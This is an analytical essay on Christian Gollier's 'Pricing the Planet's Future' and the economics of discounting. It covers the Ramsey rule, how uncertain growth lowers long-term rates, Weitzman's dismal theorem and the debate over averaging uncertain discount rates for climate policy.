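# Christian Gollier's "Pricing the Planet's Future" and discounting under deep uncertainty

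## The book and the basic rule for discounting

*Pricing the Planet's Future* (2012) is a book by the economist Christian Gollier about the social discount rate, the minimum annual rate of return a public investment must earn to be worth its cost to society. The choice of rate matters most when one generation pays and a much later one benefits, as with climate change, nuclear waste or public debt. Gollier has taught at the Toulouse School of Economics since 1992, and his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists eleven years as a lead author for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

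Gollier wrote the book to help build a consensus on how society should value the future. A draft appeared in 2010, and *Pricing the future* (2010), from the Institut Louis Bachelier, contrasted it with histories of why civilisations rise and fall. Gollier wanted to know which investments to make now. The book has fourteen chapters in four parts. Part I derives the basic rule and adds uncertainty about economic growth. Part II, the longest, examines how the discount rate should vary with the time until the benefit arrives. Part III covers inequality, non-monetary benefits and alternative criteria for making decisions, and Part IV covers projects whose own benefits are uncertain. Nine chapters draw on articles that Gollier, once with a co-author, published in journals between 2001 and 2011. His main advice is to use a discount rate of about twice the expected growth rate for benefits five to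 ten years away, and only 1 to 2 per cent for very distant ones, because distant growth is so uncertain.

### Why the rate matters so much

A benefit B arriving in t years has a present value of B/(1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate. A project passes a cost–benefit test if the total present value of its benefits exceeds that of its costs. Because the rate compounds, small differences in it have enormous effects on present value over long periods. *Peut-on fixer scientifiquement le prix du futur de la planète ?* (2013), a review of the book by the economist Gilles Rotillon, gives the example of a million euros due in 300 years, which is worth about 50,000 euros today at a rate of 1 per cent but less than 50 cents at 5 per cent.

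A few years earlier, economists had disagreed publicly over the discount rate to use for climate policy. In late 2006 the British government presented the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change led by Nicholas Stern. Stern's team discounted at 1.4 per cent and recommended deep, immediate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. William Nordhaus of Yale used a much higher rate and favoured modest cuts that would deepen over the decades. Rotillon gives Nordhaus's rate as 6 per cent; Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, uses a 5 per cent return on capital for illustration.

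Martin Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, reduced the dispute to whether to give up 1 per cent of GDP now to prevent damage worth 5 per cent of GDP in a hundred years. For the same climate damage, the benefits are 4.5 times the costs with Stern's numbers, but only about a tenth of the costs with a 6 per cent discount rate and 2 per cent growth.

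### Three places to look for a rate

Gollier's opening chapter gives three ways to determine the discount rate. The first is to use the interest rate in financial markets. The second is to use the return on an extra dollar of productive capital, such as machinery or infrastructure. The third is to ask what return people would need to give up consumption now for consumption later.

If markets work perfectly and everybody saves the amount that suits them best, the three numbers are equal. If the market pays 4 per cent and people require only 3, they save more. As they move consumption into the future, each extra dollar saved is worth less to them, so the return they require rises until it equals the market rate. Firms borrow and invest for as long as new capital earns more than the loan costs, which brings the return on capital down to the market rate.

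This argument weakens over centuries. Gollier (2025), in *The discounting controversy*, notes that future generations cannot trade in today's markets and that there are no risk-free assets with very long maturities. Gollier and Hammitt (2014), in *The long run discount rate controversy*, limit the market method to horizons of 20 or 30 years. They also show that the market and ethical methods can give very different rates. Ten-year US government bonds returned 1.9 per cent a year after inflation between 1900 and 2006, and short-term bills returned 1.0 per cent, whereas the ethical calculation below gives 4 per cent.

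Gollier and Hammitt trace the difference to who pays. If a government funds a flood barrier by taking money from other safe investments, future people lose what those investments would have earned, so the barrier's return has to exceed the interest rate. If people today pay for it by consuming less, one generation gives something up for another, and somebody has to judge how large the gain must be to justify the loss.

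### John, Croesus and the Ramsey rule

Gollier makes that judgement most clearly in a later survey, *Discounting* (2024), with a thought experiment adapted from the economist Arthur Okun. Croesus consumes twice as much as John. A policy would take one dollar from John and give x dollars to Croesus. People must choose the smallest x they would accept without knowing which of the two they will be, a condition moral philosophers call a "veil of ignorance". They should refuse x = 1, because the policy would then make the community more unequal and no richer. Gollier assumes that they settle on x = 4, based on estimates in the literature. All the results that follow depend on this assumption.

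Now suppose John lives today and Croesus lives 35 years from now. An economy that grows at 2 per cent a year doubles its consumption in 35 years, so the average person will then be twice as rich as today. By the same reasoning, a dollar given up today must produce 4 dollars in 35 years. Money that quadruples in 35 years grows at 4 per cent a year, so the discount rate is 4 per cent.

The algebra extends this to any growth rate. Suppose that a person who consumes C has wellbeing U(C) = C^(1−γ)/(1−γ). An extra dollar then adds U′(C) = C^(−γ), which shrinks as the person gets richer, and shrinks faster when γ is larger. This is why γ measures inequality aversion. Accepting the policy at exactly x = 4 means that

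C^(−γ) = 4 × (2C)^(−γ), so 2^γ = 4 and γ = 2.

If consumption grows at rate g, a person t years from now consumes C₀e^(gt), and a dollar for that person is worth

U′(C_t)/U′(C₀) = e^(−γgt)

as much as a dollar today. Discounting at rate r gives the dollar a present value of e^(−rt), so r = γg. Many economists also give future wellbeing less weight simply because it comes later, at a rate δ, the rate of pure time preference. The full formula is

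r = δ + γg,

and economists call it the Ramsey rule, after Frank Ramsey, who derived it in 1928.

The discount rate depends a good deal on γ. If someone requires Croesus to gain at least 2 dollars for each dollar John loses, their γ is 1 and, at 2 per cent growth, their discount rate is 2 per cent. If they require 16 dollars, their γ is 4 and their rate is 8 per cent.

*The Ramsey Rule*, the book's second chapter, makes an egalitarian case for discounting, which people often see as selfish towards the future. In a growing economy, investing for the future means that poorer people today sacrifice for richer people later, and they should do so only for a good return. Gollier accepts the awkward implication that if a dollar counts for less in 2060 because people will be richer then, it should also count for less when it goes to a rich person today. Most cost–benefit analyses ignore this.

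### Why Gollier sets δ at zero

Individuals are impatient, which Gollier finds perfectly reasonable within one life, but he objects to applying that impatience to other people. A positive δ gives people's wellbeing less weight because they were born later, which Gollier and Hammitt put on a par with racism and sexism. Setting δ to zero raises the technical worry that wellbeing added up over an infinite future gives an infinite total. Gollier answers that the future is finite, because the Earth will last only as long as the Sun.

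Setting δ at zero still leaves a discount rate of 4 per cent, because δ and r apply to different things. The rate r applies to dollars, or to the consumption they buy, and δ applies to wellbeing. With δ = 0 and γ = 2, the happiness of someone living 35 years from now counts in full. A dollar given to that person counts for a quarter of a dollar today because it does a quarter as much good. (The vocabulary is a trap for anyone who goes on to read Nordhaus, who uses "social discount rate" for δ alone.)

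In the quarrel over Stern, the two sides put different values into this rule. Stern's 1.4 per cent comes from δ = 0.1 per cent, γ = 1 and growth (g) of 1.3 per cent. Weitzman's 6 per cent comes from a "trio of twos", with δ and g at 2 per cent each and γ = 2. Nordhaus tested the effect of changing δ and γ in his own model of the climate and the economy, which calculates the best price to put on carbon emissions. In the standard version, δ starts at 3 per cent and γ is 1, and the price for 2005 was about $17 per ton of carbon. When he changed only δ, to 0.1 per cent, the price rose to $159. He then kept δ at 0.1 per cent but raised γ to 2.25, so that the model again matched actual saving and returns on capital, and the price fell to just under $20.

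Equal treatment of generations leads to Stern's conclusions when combined with a low γ, but not by itself. Nordhaus's most striking objection to the Stern Review also depends on a low γ. He imagines a flaw in the climate system that would cost 0.01 per cent of output every year from 2200 onwards, and calculates that the Review's assumptions would justify paying 15 per cent of a year's world consumption today to remove it. With Gollier's values (δ = 0, γ = 2, 2 per cent growth), the justified payment drops to roughly 0.01 per cent of a year's consumption.

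### Is γ a scientific number?

Specialist reviewers liked the book. Ben Groom (2013), in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, called it "a technically adept compendium of ideas on social discounting", though not one for faint-hearted newcomers. Antony Millner (2014) recommended it to technically prepared readers as an introduction to the research frontier. A bookseller's listing quotes both reviews, and booksellers tend to choose favourable passages. Groom also observed that Gollier sees the whole subject through the Ramsey framework. Rotillon made the same observation and thought this was where the book went wrong.

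Gollier claims a solid scientific basis for a near-term rate of about 3.6 per cent in developed countries, which is the 4 per cent above less a small allowance for uncertain growth. Rotillon replies that the figure depends on γ = 2, which Gollier defends as "reasonable" although published estimates range from 0.7 to 15 or more. In his view, the Ramsey rule replaces one unknown number with two others. He cites Weitzman, who was equally happy with δ = 1 per cent and γ = 2.5, or with δ = 0 and γ = 3. Both pairs give 6 per cent at 2 per cent growth, and Rotillon suspects that Weitzman had the 6 in mind first. France's official rate of 4 per cent, set in 2005, invites a similar suspicion, since Rotillon derives it from δ = 0 and 2 per cent growth, while Gollier and Hammitt, in one passage, derive it from δ = 1 per cent and 1.5 per cent growth.

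Gollier and Hammitt concede part of this, calling society's inequality aversion a "purely ethical parameter" on which economists have no special authority. They then use the veil of ignorance to connect it to risk aversion. To someone who may turn out to be either John or Croesus, an unequal society is a gamble, so being averse to inequality is the same as being averse to risk. Economists can estimate risk aversion from behaviour, and in macroeconomics and finance they generally put it around 2, with a looser consensus between 1 and 4.

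This improves on calling 2 reasonable, since it replaces an appeal to expertise with a question that anyone can answer, but it does not settle the value of γ. *Intergenerational Equity and the Discount Rate for Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Mertens and Rubinchik, 2006) cites estimates of risk aversion that range from one digit to three, with two-digit values from people's choices of car insurance. Gollier may also be inconsistent, because he rejects observed behaviour as a guide to δ but relies on it for γ. He could reply that people behind the veil do not know when they will be born, so they have no reason to favour the present but still have reason to fear a bad outcome. This defence works only for those who already accept the veil as the right test of fairness between generations, which is an ethical choice.

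Rotillon would rather get rid of γ, and he is surprised that Gollier never mentions Mertens and Rubinchik's method for doing so. They rescale each person's wellbeing so that the worst feasible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, then add up the scores. In their simplest model, policies move consumption a fixed percentage above or below a trend that grows at rate g. The gap in wellbeing between the best and worst policies then changes over time in proportion to e^((1−γ)gt). Dividing the value of an extra dollar, e^(−γgt), by that gap leaves e^(−gt), so γ cancels and the discount rate equals the growth rate. The draft of their paper gives this rate as 2 to 2.5 per cent. *Intergenerational Equity and the Discount Rate for Policy Analysis*, the version published in 2012, the same year as Gollier's book, gives 2 per cent.

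Rotillon argues that people can at least debate growth forecasts on objective grounds. But a discount rate equal to growth is what the Ramsey rule gives with δ = 0 and γ = 1. In the thought experiment, this means accepting the policy once Croesus gains 2 dollars for each dollar John loses. The rescaling still involves an ethical judgement, because it counts a 1 per cent gain for a rich generation as equal to a 1 per cent gain for a poor one. Anyone who thinks the poor generation's gain matters more will reject the rescaling for the same reason they would choose a γ above 1.

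Rotillon's complaint about g is harder to answer. Gollier takes growth from GDP statistics, which leave out pollution and the depletion of natural resources. If true growth is lower, the rule produces too high a rate and too few environmental projects pass. Gollier gives a partial reply in *Discounting*. If an ecosystem's services will rise in value by some percentage each year as they become scarcer, an analyst can subtract that percentage from the rate used for them. This lowers the rate for a forest or a fishery but leaves the growth figure unchanged for everything else. Rotillon adds that future people might be poorer than people today. Gollier agrees that the argument from inequality then reverses and the discount rate becomes negative. At −2 per cent, a euro due next year is worth about 1.02 euros now.

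## How uncertain growth lowers long-term discount rates

A discount rate of 4 per cent is based on the assumption that consumption is certain to grow by 2 per cent a year. Over a century, growth of 1 per cent would make people 2.7 times as rich as today, growth of 3 per cent would make them 20 times as rich, and a shrinking economy would make them poorer. Gollier argues that this uncertainty is itself a reason to use a lower rate, especially for distant benefits. He treats the benefits as certain and only the wealth of the people who receive them as uncertain.

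### Prudence

In the story of John and Croesus, a dollar is worth a quarter of a dollar today if it goes to someone who is sure to be twice as rich as John. Suppose instead that this future person is equally likely to consume as much as John or three times as much, so that the average is still twice John's consumption. With γ = 2, the dollar is worth a full dollar in the first case and a ninth of a dollar in the second, or about 56 cents on average. For a dollar received in 35 years, this uncertainty lowers the discount rate from 4 per cent to about 1.7 per cent.

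The value more than doubles because an extra dollar gains more value when a person gets poorer than it loses when they get richer by the same amount. This means marginal utility is convex, and economists call a person with such preferences prudent. A risk-averse person dislikes uncertainty, while a prudent person responds to it by saving more. If marginal utility fell in a straight line as consumption rose, people would still dislike risk, but the good and bad cases would cancel out and uncertainty would not make them save more. With U′(C) = C^(−γ), marginal utility is convex for any positive γ, so everyone in Gollier's model is prudent.

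Keynes suggested that people save more when their future income is less certain. Gollier (2012) applies this idea to society in the book's third chapter, *Extending the Ramsey Rule to an Uncertain Economic Growth*. If it makes sense for a household to save more when the future is uncertain, it also makes sense for a community, which does so by accepting a lower return on its investments.

### Two versions of the same small correction

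To put a number on this, let X be the growth in the logarithm of consumption over t years, so that C_t = C₀e^X. Suppose X has a normal distribution with mean μt and variance σ²t, where μ is average yearly log growth and σ is its volatility. A sure dollar in t years is worth the average of e^(−γX) today. For a normal variable, that average is

e^(−γμt + 0.5γ²σ²t).

Setting this equal to e^(−rt) gives the extended Ramsey rule,

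r = γμ − 0.5γ²σ².

The wealth effect is γμ, and the precautionary effect is the amount subtracted from it. In his 2024 survey, Gollier uses γ = 2, with μ = 2 per cent and σ = 3 per cent to roughly match the record of Western countries over the past century. The precautionary effect is then 0.18 percentage points and the discount rate is 3.82 per cent.

According to Rotillon, the book makes a larger cut, from 4 per cent to about 3.6. Two assumptions probably explain the difference. One is whether "2 per cent growth" refers to mean log growth, μ, or to the growth rate of expected consumption, g. Variation in log growth raises expected consumption slightly, so g = μ + 0.5σ². In terms of g, the rule is r = γg − 0.5γ(γ + 1)σ². Gollier and Hammitt set g at 2 per cent, keep σ at 3 per cent, and get a rate of 3.73 per cent.

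The other assumption is volatility. Gollier (2011), in *On the Underestimation of the Precautionary Effect in Discounting*, an article on which the third chapter draws, cites a volatility of 3.6 per cent for American consumption between 1889 and 1978. This gives a precautionary effect of 0.39 points, and 4 minus 0.39 is 3.61. (The two versions of the rule are easy to confuse. From the same American data, with growth of 1.8 per cent, Gollier derived a rate of 3.34 per cent in 2008 and 3.21 per cent in 2011.)

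Ordinary yearly ups and downs in growth don't change the discount rate much. American growth was even steadier between 1969 and 2010, and the correction for those years is only 0.13 percentage points. If these fluctuations were the only uncertainty, Gollier would have little reason to recommend a rate of 1 or 2 per cent for the distant future.

### Why persistent shocks matter more

The extended rule also gives the same rate for every horizon, so the term structure is flat. When each year's shock is independent of the last, both the mean and the variance of log growth increase in proportion to time. Over 100 years, the wealth effect and the precautionary effect are each 100 times as large as over one year, so dividing by 100 gives the same annual rate of 3.82 per cent.

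Independent shocks also imply a surprisingly safe future, because good and bad years largely offset each other. With μ = 2 per cent and σ = 3 per cent, there is a 95 per cent chance that people a century from now will be between 4 and 13 times as rich as people are today.

If a bad year makes further bad years more likely, the shocks accumulate. Variance then grows faster than time, and the precautionary effect lowers long-term rates more. Gollier (2008) tried several forms of persistence in *Discounting with fat-tailed economic growth*. In one, growth reverts to its average, but 30 per cent of each year's deviation carries over into the next. This doubles the precautionary effect in the long run, but most of the change happens within a few years, so it gives little reason for rates to keep falling over centuries.

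In another model, the economy switches between a good state, in which consumption grows by 2.25 per cent a year, and a bad state, in which it falls by 6.78 per cent a year. These figures come from a statistical study of the United States between 1890 and 1994, and imply that the economy is in the good state 96 per cent of the time. Starting from the good state, the discount rate falls from 4.3 per cent to 3.4 per cent over 100 years. Starting from the bad state, it rises with the horizon because people expect a recovery. Gollier and Hammitt likewise thought an upward-sloping term structure suited Western economies after 2007. Persistence lowers long-term rates through the precautionary effect, but the current state of the economy can have the opposite effect for a while.

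### Not knowing the average growth rate

The most powerful form of persistence in Gollier's work comes from ignorance of the growth process, which he calls parametric uncertainty. His 2024 survey gives the example of an economy that either grows by 2 per cent or shrinks by 1 per cent each year. If each outcome is known to have a 50 per cent probability, the chance of two bad years in a row is 25 per cent. Suppose instead that the probability of a bad year is either 10 or 90 per cent, and that each is equally likely. The chance of one bad year is still 50 per cent, so the discount rate for a benefit due next year does not change. But the chance of two bad years in a row rises to 41 per cent, because a bad first year makes it more likely that the probability of a bad year is 90 per cent.

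Gollier's *Evaluation of long-dated assets* (2015) showed that this pattern holds generally when the yearly shocks are independent. Uncertainty about average growth, volatility or the probability of a disaster does not change the shortest-term rate, but it makes risk-free rates decline with maturity.

The simplest formula assumes normally distributed beliefs about average growth, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ_μ. For any given μ, the dollar is worth e^(−γμt + 0.5γ²σ²t), as before. Averaging over the possible values of μ multiplies this by another precautionary term, e^(0.5γ²σ_μ²t²), and the rate becomes

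r = γμ₀ − 0.5γ²(σ² + σ_μ²t).

The t² term appears because an error in the average growth rate repeats every year. If average growth turns out one percentage point lower than expected, log consumption is 0.01 lower after one year and 1.00 lower after a hundred.

For example, with γ = 2, μ₀ = 2 per cent, σ = 3 per cent and σ_μ = 1 per cent, the rate starts at 3.82 per cent and falls by 0.02 percentage points for each year of delay. It is 1.82 per cent at 100 years and reaches zero at about 191 years. A sure 1,000 dollars a century from now is worth 162 dollars today, compared with 22 dollars at a constant 3.82 per cent. Uncertainty about mean growth also widens the 95 per cent range for consumption after a century. Without it, the range is 4 to 13 times today's level; with it, the range is from slightly below today's level to 57 times that level.

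In Gollier's example, consumption has a 90 per cent chance of growing at 2.33 per cent a year for ever and a 10 per cent chance of shrinking at 1 per cent a year for ever, so expected growth is 2 per cent. With γ = 2, the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 4.66 per cent if consumption grows and −2 per cent if it shrinks. (Gollier's text gives the first rate as 4 per cent, but his calculations use 4.66.) He calculates the present value of a sure 1,000 dollars in each future, then averages the two values.

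| Benefit due in | Value if growth is 2.33% | Value if growth is −1% | Average value | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $954 | $1,020 | $961 | 3.98% |
| 100 years | $9 | $7,389 | $747 | 0.29% |

The bad future accounts for about a tenth of the value of the benefit due next year, in line with its probability, but 99 per cent of the value of the benefit due in a century. A guaranteed benefit in a century is therefore valuable almost entirely because it might go to people poorer than we are. Its value depends heavily on how likely that is. If the bad future had a probability of 1 per cent instead of 10, the benefit would be worth 83 dollars and the discount rate would be about 2.5 per cent.

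### How uncertain is average growth?

How far uncertainty about growth lowers the long-term rate depends on how well past growth predicts future growth. If annual growth has a volatility of 3 per cent and shocks are independent, a century of data would give an estimate of average growth with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. Setting σ_μ to 0.3 points gives a 100-year rate of 3.64 per cent, only slightly below the starting rate. Justifying a much lower rate requires believing that future growth may differ from past growth by more than the historical record of a country like the United States suggests.

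Experts seem to think long-run growth is more uncertain than independent yearly shocks would make it. Gollier's survey cites a study that combined 13 experts' forecasts of world growth between 2010 and 2100. The combined forecast had a mean of 2.1 per cent a year and a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, whereas independent yearly shocks alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.3. Gollier derives a 90-year discount rate of 2.4 per cent from these forecasts, although the printed figures give about 2.0.

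In the 2011 article, Gollier looked for evidence in other countries, using income per person in 190 countries from 1969 to 2010. He first applied the extended rule to each country separately. The precautionary effect averaged 1 percentage point. The discount rate averaged 2.54 per cent and ranged from −15.30 per cent for Liberia to 14.82 per cent for China.

These rates assume that each country's average growth will never change. Gollier found it hard to believe that China would always grow at nearly 8 per cent, or that Zaire's economy would always shrink. He therefore treated each country's record as one draw from a single worldwide distribution, and assumed that every country's growth over the next 41 years would be a new draw from it. Across countries, log growth over the whole period averaged 66 per cent, with a standard deviation of 72 per cent. Subtracting the precautionary effect of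 3.81 per cent a year from the wealth effect of 4.48 per cent leaves a discount rate of 0.67 per cent. Gollier recommends a rate of about 0.7 per cent for horizons beyond 40 years.

This is his boldest estimate, and it depends mostly on the urn, which gives France the same chance as Liberia of a Liberian outcome over the next four decades. The urn also counts Samoa as heavily as China, and weighting countries by population raises the rate to 1.59 per cent. Gollier calls the model an over-simplification and notes that it ignores the tendency of poor countries to catch up with rich ones, which would raise the rate. Still, the study shows that four decades can turn out very differently for different countries, which a single stable country's record cannot show.

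The book's 1 to 2 per cent for very distant benefits is less extreme. Its short-term rate is twice expected growth, which is the Ramsey rule with γ = 2, because uncertainty has little effect over short horizons. The long-term rate is compatible with a wider range of ethical views than it might seem. With certain growth of 2 per cent, values of γ of 1, 2 and 3 give discount rates of 2, 4 and 6 per cent. In the illustration with σ_μ = 1 per cent, they give 1.5, 1.8 and 1.1 per cent at 100 years. The wealth effect is proportional to γ, but the precautionary effect is proportional to γ². At γ = 4 the rate is −0.7 per cent, so the people most averse to inequality would choose the lowest rate here, although they would choose the highest if growth were certain.

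This weakens Rotillon's complaint that everything depends on an arbitrary γ, at least for long horizons, but the result depends on σ_μ instead. With γ = 2, a σ_μ of 0.5 per cent gives a 100-year rate of 3.3 per cent, and a σ_μ of 1.5 per cent gives −0.7 per cent.

France's 2005 schedule used a cautious version of the same idea. Gollier and Hammitt describe it as a compromise that assumes a two-thirds chance that growth will be 2 per cent for ever and a one-third chance that it will be 0.5 per cent. With δ = 1 per cent and γ = 2, the corresponding discount rates are 5 and 2 per cent. Their probability-weighted average, 4 per cent, is the official rate for the first 30 years, and the official rate after that is 2 per cent.

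### The tails decide the answer

In the formula with normally distributed beliefs, the rate keeps falling as the horizon lengthens. In the illustration it is −2.18 per cent at 300 years, so a certain 1,000 dollars due then is worth about 690,000 dollars today. Well before the rate turns negative, after about 96 years, further delay starts to make a benefit more valuable. For example, 1,000 dollars due in 150 years is worth 292 dollars today, compared with 162 dollars for the same sum due in 100 years. The formula implies that, for long enough horizons, society should give up almost anything today to deliver a small certain benefit.

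The cause is the lower tail of the normal distribution, which assigns some probability to even disastrous growth rates. In the illustration, half of the present value of the benefit at 200 years comes from futures in which growth averages below −2 per cent a year over that period, leaving people with less than 2 per cent of today's consumption. Under the assumed beliefs, these futures have a combined probability of about 1 in 30,000.

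Gollier and Hammitt keep the discount rate from falling without limit by setting a minimum possible growth rate. The discount rate then levels off at the value that the extended rule gives for that minimum. The table compares normally distributed beliefs about average growth with a simple alternative in which average growth is either 1 or 3 per cent, with equal odds. Both have a mean of 2 per cent and a standard deviation of 1 per cent.

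| Years until the benefit | Rate with normal beliefs | Rate with growth of 1% or 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 3.82% | 3.82% |
| 50 | 2.82% | 2.95% |
| 100 | 1.82% | 2.49% |
| 200 | −0.18% | 2.17% |
| 300 | −2.18% | 2.05% |

The two columns nearly agree for the first 50 years but differ greatly after 200. The difference comes from the possibility that growth averages −2 per cent for the next two centuries. Two centuries of growth data help us estimate the mean and standard deviation of growth, but they provide almost no evidence about that possibility.

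Uncertainty about volatility creates the same difficulty in a more severe form. In one of Gollier's examples from 2008, the variance of growth is probably half its historical value but has a 1 in 19 chance of being ten times the historical value. The discount rate starts at 3.34 per cent and falls towards 1.01 per cent as the horizon lengthens. Weitzman had put no upper limit on volatility and found that this made the discount rate minus infinity at every horizon. As consumption approaches zero, the value of an extra dollar grows without limit, and in his model the probability of consumption falling that low does not shrink fast enough to compensate.

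Weitzman (2009), in *On modeling and interpreting the economics of catastrophic climate change*, generalised this result as the "dismal theorem". He argued that conventional cost–benefit analysis becomes much less useful when the possible losses are unlimited and nobody can confidently set a bound on them. Nordhaus, Millner and other critics replied that unlimited volatility is unrealistic and that an extra dollar cannot be infinitely valuable. Gollier also called the specification unrealistic. The critics have a good case against an infinite value, but a finite answer still depends on where one sets the limit. With γ = 2, a floor on consumption at a tenth of today's level caps the value of an extra dollar at 100 times its value now, and a floor at a hundredth caps it at 10,000 times.

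*Testing the dismal theorem* looked for this problem in estimates of the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide. It measured how slowly probability falls as the estimates rise in three widely used models of climate and the economy. Two of the models did not support the theorem, but the third did at low discount rates. A set of previously published estimates gave the theorem qualified support. These tests use model output, which can include only the catastrophes that the models' builders allowed for.

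### Should unknown odds count extra?

The analysis so far uses the average value of an unknown probability, but many people do not judge risks that way. They prefer a 50 per cent chance of 100 dollars to a lottery whose chance of paying 100 dollars is equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent, although the overall chance is the same. Economists call this ambiguity aversion.

The leading model of ambiguity aversion, by Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, first calculates expected wellbeing under each possible set of odds. It then averages the results in a way that penalises differences between them, which gives extra weight to the worst set. In discounting, this puts more weight on futures with low growth, where an extra dollar is most valuable, so it tends to lower the risk-free rate further. Gollier and Johannes Gierlinger worked out the conditions under which it does.

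In his 2024 survey, Gollier no longer wanted policy to treat a fifty-fifty chance of 10 or 90 per cent differently from a 50 per cent chance. He thinks the two are the same, and that policymakers should not repeat the "trivial mistake" ordinary people make when they distinguish between them. He is surely right about the lottery, because the probability of each chance is known. Long-run growth is a harder case because policymakers don't know how likely each possible average is. A σ_μ of 1 per cent is a judgement, and another reasonable person could choose a figure half or twice as large. Gollier's objection therefore applies only once somebody has settled on those probabilities.

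## Uncertain discount rates and the longtermist argument about extinction

In his book, Gollier derives the discount rate from uncertainty about growth. In 1998, Martin Weitzman had taken the simpler approach of treating the discount rate itself as uncertain. He concluded that society should discount the far future at the lowest rate it considers plausible, and writers on human extinction have since used his argument.

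### Two ways to average

Suppose the right rate is either 1 per cent or 7 per cent for ever, with equal odds. The obvious compromise is 4 per cent. Weitzman's point was that a cost–benefit test uses the discount factor, e^(−rt), so that is what one should average. A dollar due in 100 years is worth 36.8 cents today at 1 per cent and about a tenth of a cent at 7 per cent. The average is 18.4 cents, which corresponds to a rate of 1.7 per cent. In general, the effective rate R(t) satisfies

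e^(−R(t)t) = Σ pᵢe^(−rᵢt),

where pᵢ is the probability of rate rᵢ. After a few decades the 7 per cent case contributes almost nothing, so all it does is halve the value that the dollar has at 1 per cent. A single halving matters less the more years it is spread over, and the effective rate sinks towards 1 per cent.

In 2004 Gollier compared future values instead of present values. A dollar not spent on the project could earn the market return, growing over 100 years to $2.72 at 1 per cent or $1,097 at 7 per cent, an average of $550. If the project has to match that average, it must return 6.3 per cent a year, and the required rate rises towards the highest plausible rate as the horizon lengthens.

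| Years until the benefit | Weitzman's average | Gollier's 2004 average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.96% | 4.04% |
| 10 | 3.56% | 4.44% |
| 50 | 2.29% | 5.71% |
| 100 | 1.69% | 6.31% |
| 300 | 1.23% | 6.77% |

A guaranteed $1,000 in a century is worth $184 today by Weitzman's average and $1.82 by Gollier's. Both averages use the same beliefs about the future, and both look reasonable.

### How the puzzle comes out

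In *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009), Gollier and Weitzman settled the matter together and conceded that neither had rigorously justified his rule. Both rules add up dollars without accounting for how much a dollar is worth to the people who gain or lose it.

In their model, capital earns a return r that is unknown but permanent. A planner must decide on a small project that costs c today and pays b for certain in year t. Immediately after the decision everybody learns r and chooses the best consumption plan for it. Write m₀ for the value of an extra dollar of consumption today and m_t for its value in year t. Both depend on r. The project is worthwhile if

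b × (average of m_t) ≥ c × (average of m₀).

People who have chosen their best plan cannot gain by saving one dollar more or less. A dollar saved becomes e^(rt) dollars, so for each possible r

m₀ = m_t e^(rt).

If we use this equation to eliminate m_t from the test, we get Weitzman's average of e^(−rt), but with each case weighted in proportion to its probability times m₀. If we eliminate m₀ instead, we get Gollier's average of e^(rt), with weights proportional to probability times m_t. Both versions of the test are the same inequality, so they must give the same discount rate.

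The numbers are simplest when γ = 1. People then consume the same amount today whatever the return, so m₀ is the same in both cases and Weitzman's 1.69 per cent is exactly right. Gollier's average needs correcting, because after a century at 7 per cent people are about 400 times as rich as they would be at 1 per cent, and an extra dollar is worth about 1/400 as much to them. The weight on the 7 per cent case therefore drops from 50 per cent to 0.25 per cent. The average that the project must match falls from $550 to $5.42, which is equivalent to 1.69 per cent a year, the same as Weitzman's rate.

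For other values of γ, Weitzman's original rule is only approximate. With δ = 0 and γ = 2, the values Gollier favours, people who learn that the return is 7 per cent immediately consume almost seven times as much as they would at 1 per cent. An extra dollar today is then worth about 48 times as much in the 1 per cent case, and the model gives a 100-year rate of 1.02 per cent. Weitzman's rule therefore undervalues the distant future here. That fits the title of an article Gollier published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2016, *Gamma discounters are short-termist*. ("Gamma discounting" is Weitzman's rule applied to rates that follow a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve that starts at zero and has a long right tail.)

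The result depends heavily on r being permanent, so that a wrong guess about it is wrong every year, like a wrong guess about average growth under parametric uncertainty. Gollier and Weitzman reply that even if returns fluctuate around a mean, nobody knows the mean. The assumption that everyone saves optimally is harder to defend, because bond returns have been far from the rate that the Ramsey rule gives. Even so, *Discounting for climate change*, a draft of the philosopher Hilary Greaves's 2017 survey, finds wide agreement that something like Weitzman's conclusion is correct, though there is still disagreement about why and under what conditions.

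### When people disagree about the rate

In 2001 Weitzman applied his rule to the opinions of 2,160 economists about the right discount rate. Their opinions imply a rate of 1.78/(45.1 + t), where t is the number of years from now, so the rate is 3.9 per cent today and 1.2 per cent after a century. Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, calculate how this declining rate affects the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more tonne. Replacing a constant 3.94 per cent with the declining rate raises the social cost by 70 per cent, from $27.3 to $46.5 per tonne of carbon.

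Their main figure is much larger. They estimated δ and γ for 79,273 people in 76 countries and calculated a social cost of carbon for each person. The average is $30.5, which is 5.6 times the $5.4 they get from a single calculation using everyone's average preferences. Under other assumptions, the ratio ranges from 2.7 to 195.

The 70 per cent is the better measure of what a declining rate adds. The factor of 5.6 comes from averaging the answers of people with different values, which the proof above doesn't justify because it concerns an unknown return on capital. Dong and colleagues compare their average to global democracy, with one vote per person, but a majority vote would presumably end up near the median person's figure, which is only $7. The estimates of δ and γ are also rough, because the survey asked about private choices over a year, and the researchers rescaled the answers to match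 about 200 economists' views on public policy.

Greaves observes that Weitzman treated disagreement about values and ignorance of facts the same way. Some later economists have said the two need different treatment, but in her view they neither argued for this nor proposed an alternative.

One alternative is to use several discount rates rather than a single one. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, combine seven rates, from 1 to 7 per cent, with six climate models. A policy's "regret" under a given rate and model is how much more it costs than the best policy for that combination. They find each policy's largest regret across the 42 combinations and choose the policy with the smallest. This requires no probabilities, so it suits deep uncertainty. It may also suit people who disagree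 about values, since it limits how bad the policy can look to any of them.

In all nine versions of their model, the policy that would be optimal at a discount rate of 2 per cent wins, and in seven of them it keeps peak warming below 2°C. Averaging would have given a similar rate. Weitzman's rule, applied to their seven rates with equal weights, gives 2.5 per cent at 100 years and 1.9 per cent at 200.

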